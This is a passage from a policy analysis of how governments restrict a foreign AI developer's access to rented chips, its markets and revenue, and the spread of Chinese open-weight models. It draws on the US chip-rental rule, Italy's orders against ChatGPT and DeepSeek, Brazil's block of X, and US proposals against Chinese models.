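The threshold is measured in total processing performance, the score BIS already uses to decide which chips need a licence. The score is based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. If a chip can work with numbers of different lengths, its highest score counts. A provider calculates the aggregate by adding up the scores of the chips it makes available to the customers in question.

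Dividing 12 million by a chip's score gives the number of chips that a provider can rent out before it needs a licence. For three generations of Nvidia chips, the results are as follows:

| Chip | Score per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

A data centre with 100,000 H100s could therefore rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without needing a licence under this part of the rule.

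The threshold is small by the standards of frontier AI. The invented lab's 50,000 H100s have a combined score of about 792 million, 66 times the threshold. The American company xAI had computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s at the end of 2025, some 870 times the threshold. A Chinese lab that could rent only 757 H100s could not match the American leaders' models by the same methods.

It could still break an agreement with a low fixed limit. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H100s would take about 39 days to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The draft would allow only 16 such chips outside monitored facilities. A threshold of 12 million units suits the American aim of staying ahead, but members of such an agreement would need a much lower one.

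The rule may also loosen over time, because the threshold is fixed while software improves. After three years at the rate of improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, 757 H100s could do what takes about 20,000 today. BIS would have to keep lowering the threshold to have the same effect on Chinese labs.

### A secondary sanction in the form of an export control

If the Malaysian company wants to rent 500 of its B200s to the Shanghai lab, it needs an American licence, because those chips together score 18 million. Neither party is American, and Malaysian law may well allow the deal. But the rule works as a secondary sanction: if the company goes ahead without a licence, the US government can stop it from getting more American chips. Nvidia and its partners dominate the market, so a company that rents out AI chips for a living would probably give up the customer to keep its supply.

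Suppliers add to the pressure because they want to avoid breaking the rule themselves. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

The American government may also punish whole countries. BIS plans to monitor for countries that tolerate evasion and is considering penalties that include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Brazil, for example, could lose sales in the United States because of what a few private data centres in São Paulo did. Trager and colleagues propose something similar for AI agreements, under which a country that failed to enforce a ban on outsiders would lose its own access to members' markets.

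Legally, however, the rule is an export control. The United States claims jurisdiction over the chips themselves, partly through the foreign direct product rule, so changing their use without a license violates US law. The US government can then seek fines or criminal charges as well as cut off supplies.

The November rule is also limited because it relies on jurisdiction over chips. It applies to people who export, transfer or operate them, whereas a secondary sanction could penalise a bank that lent money to the Malaysian data centre or an engineering firm that maintained its cooling system. Members of an AI agreement would need other measures to stop others from supporting an offshore developer.

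The treatment of existing customers is closer to a sanction. Many of these rentals were apparently lawful when they began, and the stated consequence of continuing them without a licence is the loss of future chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past deployments "significant but contestable".

The rule's authorship may help explain the resemblance. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. The Treasury administers America's financial sanctions, so its officials are used to putting pressure on foreign third parties.

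### Finding the real customer

Data centres and chip exporters must now investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. Foreign providers have a strong reason to do so, because they could lose their chip supply if they get it wrong.

Providers can't protect themselves by failing to ask. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a deliberate effort to avoid the facts. If a new company with six employees asks for 2,000 B200s and its engineers always connect from Shanghai, the provider has good reason to suspect that someone in Shanghai is the real customer.

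A more careful lab would be harder to catch. It might have a friendly investor set up a company in Dubai, hire a few local engineers and rent the chips in that company's name. The rule would apply, because it covers indirect access and computing provided "to or for" a barred company, but the provider would see a Dubai company with a non-Chinese owner that paid its bills. A provider that earns millions from such a customer may not investigate closely whether someone else is behind it.

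Another problem is the rule's exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose the videos on a social media site. Chinese firms may go on renting chips without limit for these systems, but the same chips can train a language model. ByteDance, which developed TikTok, builds both kinds of system. A provider would have to know what a customer was using the chips for, and most customers do not want a provider inspecting their code and data.

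A lab could also split its rentals among unrelated companies. Ten providers could each rent it 700 H100s, for a total of 7,000, without any of them passing the threshold. If the lab connected these chips for a single training run, BIS might treat the sites as linked, but each provider would see only its own part. Training across many sites is possible but difficult, because the chips must keep exchanging results and long distances slow the exchange.

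Answering users' questions is much easier to divide up than training, because a small group of chips can handle each question alone. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese labs may move training to China and run finished models abroad. The rule is therefore likely to restrict training more than use, which is the aim of most proposed AI agreements.

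The rule covers chips that are already abroad, but its main threat is the loss of future supplies, so a company that owns 50,000 H100s and plans to buy no more has little to fear. It could keep renting them to a barred lab for as long as the chips lasted. BIS could try to fine the company, but would have trouble collecting if the company had no American business.

Tracking chips would help less with rented computing than it does with smuggling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes an Nvidia tool that checks the location of chips at neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia has not given a start date for the tool. It is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to show that a server has moved from Malaysia to Shanghai. But a rented server stays in Malaysia, and its location does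 not show who is using it.

BIS has to do all this while processing many more applications. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises doubts about whether it can enforce the rule. The agency must now decide which data centres around the world may serve Chinese customers, and review both chip exports to five more countries and the reports from exempt American companies. If it doesn't have enough staff, it can either approve applications after a quick look or keep honest buyers waiting while it investigates properly.

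Despite these problems, the rule will probably work well against large rentals and poorly against many small ones. A lab that needs tens of thousands of connected chips has few possible suppliers, and those suppliers usually want to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips.

### The government's reasons and industry's objections

BIS calls the rule a "logical extension" of its existing controls. If a Chinese company needs a licence to own 1,000 B200s in Malaysia because of what it might do with them, it makes little sense to let it use 1,000 that belong to someone else. BIS fears that models trained on rented chips could help a hostile government develop weapons, spy on computer networks and spread disinformation. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, cites another aim, protecting America's lead in AI (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was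 Exploiting*, 2026).

Companies complain that the rule took effect before they could comment on it, a procedure often reserved for emergencies, and that they must pay to trace their customers' owners. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider submitting comments on the threshold and on the method of adding up computing power across sites. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule.

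Some of that business may have been what the rule was meant to stop. The requirement for the five countries is harder to defend, because it also affects companies with no Chinese customers. A Singaporean cloud company now needs a licence for its next servers, while an American competitor in Singapore can receive the same servers under the exemption. The government can correctly answer that it has more control over American companies. But an AI agreement that favoured members' own cloud companies in this way would look like the disguised protectionism that trade law forbids.

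The strongest argument for allowing rentals is that a government can have a foreign lab's rented chips switched off later, whereas it cannot recover chips the lab has bought. Rentals also leave records that inspectors can examine. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows non-members to rent chips in member states for this reason. If the November rule drives Chinese labs back to China, the United States will lose both advantages, and Huawei will gain customers.

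For the next few years, though, Chinese factories would struggle to replace the rented chips. ChinaTalk estimates that those chips provide more computing power than Huawei is expected to produce this year. The Chinese government could replace much of that computing power by admitting the H200s held up in Hong Kong, which a separate American policy allowed China to buy. The rule would then have moved Chinese training onto those H200s.

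### Barring customers for what they do

The rule identifies barred customers mainly by where they are headquartered, which suits a policy aimed at China better than it would suit an AI agreement. If the invented lab were in a country not under an American arms embargo, the rule would not stop it from renting 50,000 chips. A Chinese hospital group would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to analyse scans, however carefully it used them.

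Members of an agreement could replace the embargo list with a list of non-members. Providers would find this fairly simple to apply, but it would treat a careful lab in a non-member state the same as a reckless one. Neither lab could regain access by changing its behaviour, so all the pressure would fall on its government.

The alternative is to bar developers that do not follow the agreement's rules, wherever they are based. Trager and colleagues suggest doing this by requiring data centres to check a register of licensed developers and turn away firms without a licence for large-scale computing. It would no longer matter much whether a Dubai company was secretly working for someone else, because it could not rent many chips without a licence. To get one, a shell company would have to persuade a regulator.

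Members would still need to decide how much computing required a licence. The American threshold counts how many chips a customer can use at once, but the limit in the draft treaty is a total number of operations. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. At 40% of that speed, the limit works out at:

10^24 ÷ (989 trillion × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 700,000 chip-hours

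Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing. An agreement could require a licence for any customer that used more than, say, 70,000 H100-hours in a year, which is about 100 chips running nonstop for a month.

But billing records do not show what the chips were doing. A customer billed for 700,000 chip-hours could have trained one model above the limit or run a translation service on 80 chips for a year. Regulators would need to inspect large customers, or at least require them to describe their work and penalise false answers. They would also have to combine records from different providers, since a developer could otherwise spread its training across twelve providers, using 60,000 chip-hours at each.

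Members could combine the two approaches by requiring any large customer based in a non-member state to have a licence, and granting one if the customer accepted inspections and stayed within the agreement's limits. The invented lab could keep its rented chips on those terms even if its government never signed. That would give the lab a reason to comply, but would also give its government less reason to join.

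## Bans on foreign AI services and the use of VPNs

A developer that keeps its chips still needs revenue to pay for them. Members of an AI agreement could make that revenue harder to earn by banning the developer's service from their markets, as Italy did with two AI companies and Brazil did with a social network. A ban can aim to stop people from using the service or to cut off the company's income from it, and it may cut off the income even if people keep using the service.

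### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy used data protection law both times. Its data protection authority, the Garante, enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows it to limit or ban a company's handling of personal data. A chatbot company cannot serve people without handling their accounts and messages, so such an order amounts to a ban on the service.

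The president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued the first order on 30 March 2023, temporarily limiting OpenAI's handling of data for ChatGPT (Liguori and Foco, 2023). The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train the model. Its other grounds included false information about people in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI offered the service only to people over 13 (Garante Privacy, 2024).

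The order bound only OpenAI, which closed ChatGPT to Italian users itself, so app stores and network operators did not have to act. The authority's board ratified the decision on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). The authority then offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April. OpenAI had to tell people more about its use of their data, respect the rights of users and non-users, and settle the legal basis for its training (Garante Privacy, *ChatGPT*). ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. According to Fortune (2025), the authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company said it would appeal.

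The second order, against the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, went much less smoothly. On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked them for information. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, had removed their app from the Italian stores, and were not subject to the GDPR. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to immediately stop handling the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) mentions fines and a criminal penalty for disobeying.

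This order was also addressed only to the developer, but DeepSeek did not cut off access in Italy. The order records that DeepSeek's website still worked, and CADE's *Italy blocks DeepSeek chatbot over privacy concerns* reports that people who had already installed the app could keep using it. It is unclear whether the authority caused the app's removal. Its president told ANSA (2025) that he did not know, and Italy's competition authority, AGCM, calls the removal voluntary.

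The Garante's order that DeepSeek stop handling Italians' data apparently remains in force. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025) gives no date for its revocation, and neither does Punto Informatico's *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, a July 2026 article on the Garante's annual report. The consumer advice centre ECC-Net Italia writes that DeepSeek was "reinstated" after it made commitments on data protection, but the other evidence does not support this. Meanwhile, the competition authority (AGCM) opened a separate case over false answers and closed it after DeepSeek made binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments* (2026)). DeepSeek now shows its users warnings in Italian, according to AGCM (2026).

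OpenAI had more to lose than DeepSeek, which probably explains much of the difference in their responses. OpenAI sold subscriptions in Europe and wanted to stay there. DeepSeek offered its chatbot free, had no office outside China and denied operating in the Italian market. An offshore developer that earned nothing in member states could also ignore such an order, and members would then need app stores, banks or network operators to enforce it.

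### What Italian programmers did without ChatGPT

Italy's sudden ban on ChatGPT in 2023 let economists measure how a ban affects users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied 8,193 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared the 1,786 users in Italy with the rest, who were in Austria and France, before and after the ban.

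The main measure was whether a programmer released a finished version of a piece of software on a given day. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of a release fell by 1.2 percentage points, roughly half the average of about 2.4%. The fall lasted two working days. There was no fall among users who listed no organisation, and broader measures of output did not change significantly in either group.

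Italians also looked for ways round the ban. Google searches about VPNs jumped on the first working day and returned to normal over the next three. Tor is a network that hides where a user is connecting from, and its use through bridges, unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by nearly a tenth. Kreitmeir and Raschky concluded that programmers had lost two days finding a way back in. But searches would also have returned to normal if people had given up, and neither measure shows how many reached ChatGPT.

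Kreitmeir and Raschky's later work casts doubt on the figure of one half. They replaced the paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It finds no significant overall fall in output, although Italians closed fewer of the reported problems in their software. Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive, possibly because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant based on OpenAI's models, stayed available throughout the ban.

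A longer study suggests the opposite. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. Italian users' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4% during the ban. It fell by about 15% among the least experienced quarter and did not change significantly among the rest.

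Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the short period in the earlier work, which compared four working days on each side of the ban. That can't be the whole explanation, because they get much the same result from the first week alone. The two teams also used different comparison countries and measures of output. If more and more programmers had used VPNs to get back to ChatGPT, the loss that Bonabi and colleagues measured should have shrunk after the first week. It didn't, which suggests that many programmers worked without ChatGPT during the ban.

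### Use in countries where the service was never allowed

Four weeks may be too short for people to organise a way round a ban. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, where the government also blocks it. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific papers from countries where OpenAI does not offer it. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve". The researchers had ChatGPT polish thousands of abstracts written before its release, then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals.

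They applied the program to papers that scientists had posted online before publication. By August 2023 it detected ChatGPT in about 22% of the papers from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access to ChatGPT. In the first two months after its release, when ChatGPT had no real competitors, the difference was not statistically significant.

Higher use where ChatGPT was unavailable does not mean that bans made scientists more eager to use it, because researchers who write in a second language have more use for a tool that polishes English. Bao and colleagues allowed for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still about two percentage points higher where ChatGPT was unavailable. Their method can't detect scientists who used ChatGPT for coding but not for writing, and it might mistake another model's prose for ChatGPT's. Even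 so, the results are hard to reconcile with a ban that kept most scientists from using ChatGPT.

All of this evidence on ChatGPT dates from 2023, when the service was a few months old and had few rivals. Someone who loses access to one chatbot today can switch to another of similar quality, so a ban on a single developer would probably send fewer people to a VPN. A ban on a whole class of models would be more like the situation in China.

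More recent research shows that getting around China's internet controls has become cheap and well organised. In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 3,431 "airports", illicit businesses that sell connections past these controls. Many advertise access to ChatGPT. Customers connect to a computer inside China, which passes their traffic to another abroad, and this is often faster than an ordinary connection to a foreign site.

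Between October 2024 and January 2025, Habib and colleagues also surveyed 1,667 people in China who regularly bypass the controls. About 55% used an airport, and those who used nothing else paid a median of $2.80 a month. The survey can't be used to estimate what share of all Chinese people bypass the controls, because its respondents came from online communities devoted to the subject. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) also describes a shadow market in access to the models themselves, without geographical restrictions.

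Websites seldom try to detect VPNs. *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) tested 154 adult websites that must check visitors' ages in some European countries, visiting them through two commercial VPNs from places with no such rule. Only one site seemed to detect and block the VPNs. A developer ordered to leave a market would have even less reason to look for VPNs, unless it faced a penalty for each user who got through.

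### Brazil's block of X

Brazil tried penalising the users. On 30 August 2024 Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court judge, ordered internet providers to block the social network X throughout the country, after X had refused to suspend certain accounts, closed its Brazilian office and failed to name a legal representative. He set a fine of 50,000 reais a day (about $9,000, more than the average Brazilian worker earns in a year) for anyone who used a VPN to reach X. He also told Apple and Google to remove VPN apps from their stores, but withdrew that instruction within hours.

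Brazil's order bound many more companies than Italy's had. Some 20,000 internet providers had to apply it, and traffic to X from ordinary Brazilian connections collapsed within days. VPN companies reported a rush of sign-ups, but more than two million people, most of them apparently Brazilian, also joined the rival network Bluesky in about a week. When a social network loses most of its users, the rest may leave because there is less to read, whereas a chatbot's usefulness doesn't depend on how many other people in Brazil use it.

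On 18 September X became available again to many Brazilians without a VPN because it had started to route its traffic through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Internet providers could not block the new addresses without also blocking banks and public services. X called the change inadvertent, and Cloudflare helped to separate X's traffic so that the block could resume. An offshore developer could do the same on purpose, and members would then need a few large network companies to cooperate in enforcing a block.

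The court asked the federal police to look for people who kept posting, particularly in extreme cases, but it seems to have fined few ordinary users, if any. The threat of a fine may still have deterred people, though many would have left anyway once their friends had.

X complied after less than six weeks. It suspended the accounts, appointed a representative and paid 28.6 million reais (about $5 million) in fines, and Moraes restored the service on 8 October. By then it had lost users to competitors and advertising revenue in one of its larger markets. The court had also frozen the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company that Elon Musk controls along with X, and taken money from both companies to pay X's fines. It is impossible to say which of these losses mattered most, but the companies would have suffered them even if every determined user had kept a VPN.

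### Where a developer's income can be stopped

A VPN can hide a user's country from the developer, but it is much harder for the user to hide a payment from their own bank. Members could therefore target the money, which reaches a developer in several ways, rather than individual users.

**Card payments** are the most general point of control. A bank in a member state knows which customers hold its cards, and the card network knows which merchant they are paying. Members could order both to refuse payments to the developer. The US Congress did something similar to foreign gambling sites in 2006. PartyGaming, one of the largest, left the American market at once, while some rivals stayed for years. American prosecutors later accused these rivals of disguising bets as purchases from fake online shops for goods such as jewellery and golf balls. Chinese VPN services known as "airports" do much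 the same today, and Habib and colleagues found one whose payment page called itself a liquor and tobacco store. A developer could use a disguise like this to collect a few dollars a month from each of many individuals, but it would not get past the auditors of a large company.

App stores distribute software and collect subscriptions. The apps available to a user depend mainly on the country in which the account is registered, so a VPN alone may not bring back a missing app. Removing an app stops new installations and can stop payments through the store. As DeepSeek's case showed, it does not block the website or disable copies already on people's phones.

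Business contracts are probably the easiest source of income for a ban to cut off. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks. A company that has built a banned model into its own product would also have to send every customer's request through a VPN, and would be taking a considerable legal risk to avoid switching suppliers.

A government can restrict a foreign AI service through **public procurement** without controlling private citizens. In October 2026 the US government told civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). DeepSeek loses little directly because its chatbot is free, but government contractors may follow the same rule to be safe.

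Developers earn less from advertising when users hide their location. A user in Milan who appears to be in Singapore will see Singaporean advertisements, which are worth little to the advertiser or the developer. Members could also forbid their own companies to advertise on the service.

**Cloud marketplaces** are catalogues in which Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer other developers' models to their business customers and add the charge to the cloud bill. Members could have a model removed with an order to each of the three. (If the developer has published the weights, a cloud company may be running the model without paying it anything.)

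All of these controls require members to identify the developer behind a product. A reseller in a third country could offer a banned developer's model under a new name, and a small business might not know whose model it was buying. Someone is more likely to ask who developed the model when the contract is large.

### What the invented lab would lose

Suppose the invented lab earns $1.5 billion a year, two thirds of it from member states as before. Of that $1 billion, businesses pay $700 million and individuals pay $300 million. After a ban, all of these businesses stop using the service, while a fifth of the individuals keep using it through a VPN at the same price.

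| Source of revenue | Before the ban | VPN users can pay | Banks block payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses in member states | $700 million | 0 | 0 |
| Individuals in member states | $300 million | $60 million | 0 |
| Customers elsewhere | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Total | $1,500 million | $560 million | $500 million |

The lab keeps 20% of its individual users in member states but only 6% of its revenue there. Its total revenue falls by 63%. If banks also block the payments, the VPN users bring in no revenue, and the lab may well stop serving them, since every answer uses computing power.

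The result depends on who the customers were. If individuals had provided all the revenue from member states, the lab would have kept $200 million of it and its total revenue would have fallen by only 53%. A ban on access is therefore least effective against a popular consumer product, and adding payment controls to the ban helps most in that case.

The ban could force the lab to give up some of its chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, 50,000 chips cost $876 million a year. With revenue of $560 million, the lab could rent about 32,000 if it spent nothing on anything else. That would be a severe loss for a company, but 32,000 H100s would still pass the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues in about 22 hours, compared with 14 hours for 50,000. Members would have to bankrupt the lab to keep it under the limit, and outside funding could keep it solvent.

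### Free expression and penalties for users

Blocking a service restricts what people can read and write as well as what a company can sell. Brazil's order took a public forum away from millions of people who had broken no law. Blocks can also affect sites other than their target. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey because an order aimed at one website had cut off every site on a Google hosting service.

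Haste makes such mistakes more likely. Benedetto (2023) quotes a message in which the Italian lawyer Carlo Blengino complained that the Garante's president had signed the ChatGPT order alone. The decision was apparently too urgent to wait for the board, but the order did not explain why.

Supporters of a ban can reply that people who lose one chatbot still have others, and that freedom of speech does not include a right to buy from a particular supplier. This is reasonable when the ban covers one product and good substitutes exist. Supporters can also point out that companies can challenge a ban in court. The DeepSeek order gave the companies 60 days to do so because they were based abroad. But a company's right to appeal does little for users if the company doesn't care enough about the market to use it, and DeepSeek claimed not to operate in Italy.

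Penalties for VPN users are harder to defend. Companies use VPNs to protect their data, and journalists to protect their sources. Brazilian police could see who was still posting on X because posts are public. Conversations with a chatbot are private, so to enforce a similar fine the authorities would have to inspect people's traffic or demand records from VPN companies. Users might then turn to less trustworthy suppliers. Habib and colleagues found that customers of Chinese "airports", which sell access to proxy servers, hand personal information to unknown operators, many of whom also censor websites. Of the 15 airports they tested, 12 blocked websites of the banned Falun Gong movement.

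Defenders of penalties can answer that people will learn to ignore a ban nobody enforces, and that an unsafe model can harm people who never chose to use it. The second point has some force if members fear misuse, for example by someone who wants help with a weapon. But such a person has the most reason to hide, and a fine for using a VPN would hardly deter them. It would mostly deter people who wanted help with an essay or some code. If members only want to reduce the developer's income or put pressure on its government, they can act through banks, app stores and business customers, and need not punish individuals.

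## Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models

Banks can block payments for the hypothetical lab's newest model, but its older models are free because the lab has published their weights. Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) publish weights on a large scale. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, parts of the US government renewed their efforts to restrict such models. US officials and legislators have considered many restrictions since 2025 but have adopted few.

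### Downloads, hosting, products and the next model

A government could try to stop people from downloading a model, companies from hosting it for others, businesses from building it into their products, or the developer from making the next one.

Downloads are the hardest of these to stop. Kimi K2, a 2025 Moonshot model with about a trillion parameters, is roughly a terabyte, which a fast office connection can download in a little over two hours. Hugging Face, an American website that distributes open models, would have to remove the file if the government ordered it to, but Chinese sites would still offer it, and anyone with a copy could pass it on. Existing copies would keep working without any contact with Moonshot. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* describes an outright American ban as nearly impossible to enforce for this reason.

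Kimi K2 is too large to run on a laptop, but a small company could afford to run it. About 16 H100s have enough memory to hold the model, and renting them would cost $32 an hour at the earlier assumption of $2 per chip. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 such chips outside monitored facilities, so even its strict limits would not stop them from running a model this size.

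Commercial hosting is much easier to stop. Many users pay a company to run the model for them, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google could each drop a Chinese model within days of an order. Hosts in non-member states could continue, and some users would reach them with VPNs. But a hosting ban would not reduce the developer's revenue if the hosts had not been paying it.

Chinese open-weight models are difficult to detect inside other products. In March 2026 the American company Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this only after a user noticed the name in a technical identifier.

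TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record the source, licence and file hash of every model they use. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that identifies exact copies, but changing a single parameter changes the hash. An investigator who had both files could still compare their parameters and see that most of them nearly matched, but a company that offers its model only over the internet does not hand over the file. A model trained on an older model's answers, a method called distillation, may have no parameters in common with it. Customs officers looking for goods made with CFCs faced a similar problem, since most of those goods carried little or no residue.

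To stop the developer from building its next model, members would deny it chips, rented computing and access to their own models. This wouldn't affect copies already in circulation, but members could do it without having to find those copies.

### How many Western developers use Chinese models

Nobody has a full count of who uses Chinese open-weight models, because a company can run one on its own servers without telling anyone. The available figures come from websites that distribute models or pass requests on to them.

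*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by researchers from MIT, Hugging Face and elsewhere, estimated that Chinese models accounted for about 17% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because a company can serve a million customers from one download and an automated test may download the same file every night.

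*State of AI* (2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, measured use more directly. OpenRouter is an American company that lets programmers send requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled an average of about 13% of its traffic over a year and nearly 30% in some weeks. That traffic comes from around the world, and OpenRouter's customers are probably more eager to try new models than a typical bank or hospital.

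Both figures predate Kimi K3 and are probably too low for late 2026. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported in July, without giving figures, that American companies were increasingly using Chinese open models because they were cheaper and Kimi was about as good as domestic models.

Customers abroad also have reason to keep a copy of a Chinese open-weight model because they could lose access to American ones. In June 2026 the Trump administration placed two of Anthropic's models under export controls, which temporarily cut off existing users. No government can switch off a model stored on a customer's own machine. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some purposes, especially when their weights were open (Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*).

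### Hawley's 2025 bill

The broadest American proposal dates from January 2025, when Senator Josh Hawley introduced the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025). The bill has four main prohibitions:

1. From 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China.
2. From the same date, nobody could export such technology or intellectual property to China.
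3. Americans could not do AI research in China, or with Chinese universities and companies anywhere, or pass research information to them.
4. After a year, Americans could not invest in or lend to Chinese companies that work on AI and also assist China's military, surveillance or human rights abuses.

A company that broke the research ban could be fined up to $100 million and lose its federal contracts and licences. An individual could be fined up to $1 million. For imports and exports, the bill applies the penalties of export control law, which include up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

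The bill defines AI broadly, to include any software that "uses computation as whole or part of a system to determine outcomes", which could describe a spreadsheet. The import ban also covers chips, memory and other equipment made for AI.

The bill restricts open weights less thoroughly than its penalties suggest. It defines "export" but not "importation", so a court would have to decide whether downloading a file counts as importing it. Downloading from a Chinese website probably would count, but downloading a copy that an American had uploaded to an American website might not, because the file would already be in the country. The bill also does not forbid possessing or using a Chinese model, so a company that downloaded one on day 179 could apparently keep running it and selling its answers.

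The research ban would do more to prevent the next model, but it would also end much harmless work. For example, an American professor could not work with a colleague at a Chinese university on a medical imaging paper that used AI. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### What the Trump administration considered

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that the administration was preparing something close to a ban. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* described sanctions, liability for hosting companies and informal pressure. The Decoder took this from the Axios article, which relied on unnamed sources and gave a different account of what had already happened.

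According to Axios, US officials considered four measures in 2025. One would have added several Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Another was a public warning about the labs from the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office. A third, an executive order, would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. The Commerce Department also circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over technology supply chains against Chinese open models. Officials who opposed heavy regulation blocked all four measures.

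Axios reported in July 2026 that support for a ban was growing again. Some opponents had left the White House, national security hawks had grown louder, and the rise of Kimi K3 had revived the earlier efforts. One source expected officials to rely on procurement rules, the threat of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies that used Chinese models.

An Entity List designation would do less than its reputation suggests, because the list restricts what people may send to a company, and someone who downloads Kimi K3 is receiving something from Moonshot. Axios' source said that a designation would effectively cut off American access without a licence, but the main effect on users would be indirect, since a cautious legal department might avoid any listed company. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an interagency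 panel had approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

The liability order might have worked better. Testing cannot prove that a model contains no hidden behaviour, so a host that guaranteed the security of a Chinese model would be accepting an open-ended risk. A host that earned $1 million a year from the model would probably drop it. But people could still have downloaded the weights and run them on their own computers.

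Too much pressure on hosts could be counterproductive. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, predicted that the government would create just enough legal risk to deter regulated companies. If it also scared off large cloud companies, he wrote, startups would turn to "sketchier providers". OpenAI competes with Chinese models, so Ball has an interest in the matter, but his point about startups is sound. A large American host at least keeps its customers' data away from China and can answer an official's questions.

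No general ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found that by 15 October the government had not put the open-weight developers on the Entity List. That month, however, the administration restricted the government's own use by telling civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek.

Congress is considering wider procurement bans. The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October 2026, would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. A section of the Senate's annual defence bill would do the same for the Defense Department, naming ten developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It also covers "derivative models", those substantially derived from a restricted model by further training, distillation, merging with another model or compression. According to Zhou, neither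 proposal had become law.

The rule on derivative models addresses the problem that Cursor's case illustrates. The department could require suppliers to declare where their models came from, and a supplier that lied would risk losing its contracts and possibly prosecution. This requirement should work for most defence contractors. A similar rule for all software sold in the United States would be much harder to enforce, because the government has no contract with most sellers and would have to find the derivative models itself.

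### The short-lived control on model weights

The United States has also tried to control exports of American developers' model weights. The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created an export classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced models, those trained with at least 10^26 operations. That threshold is a hundred times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The invented lab would need about 58 days to perform 10^26 operations with all its chips.

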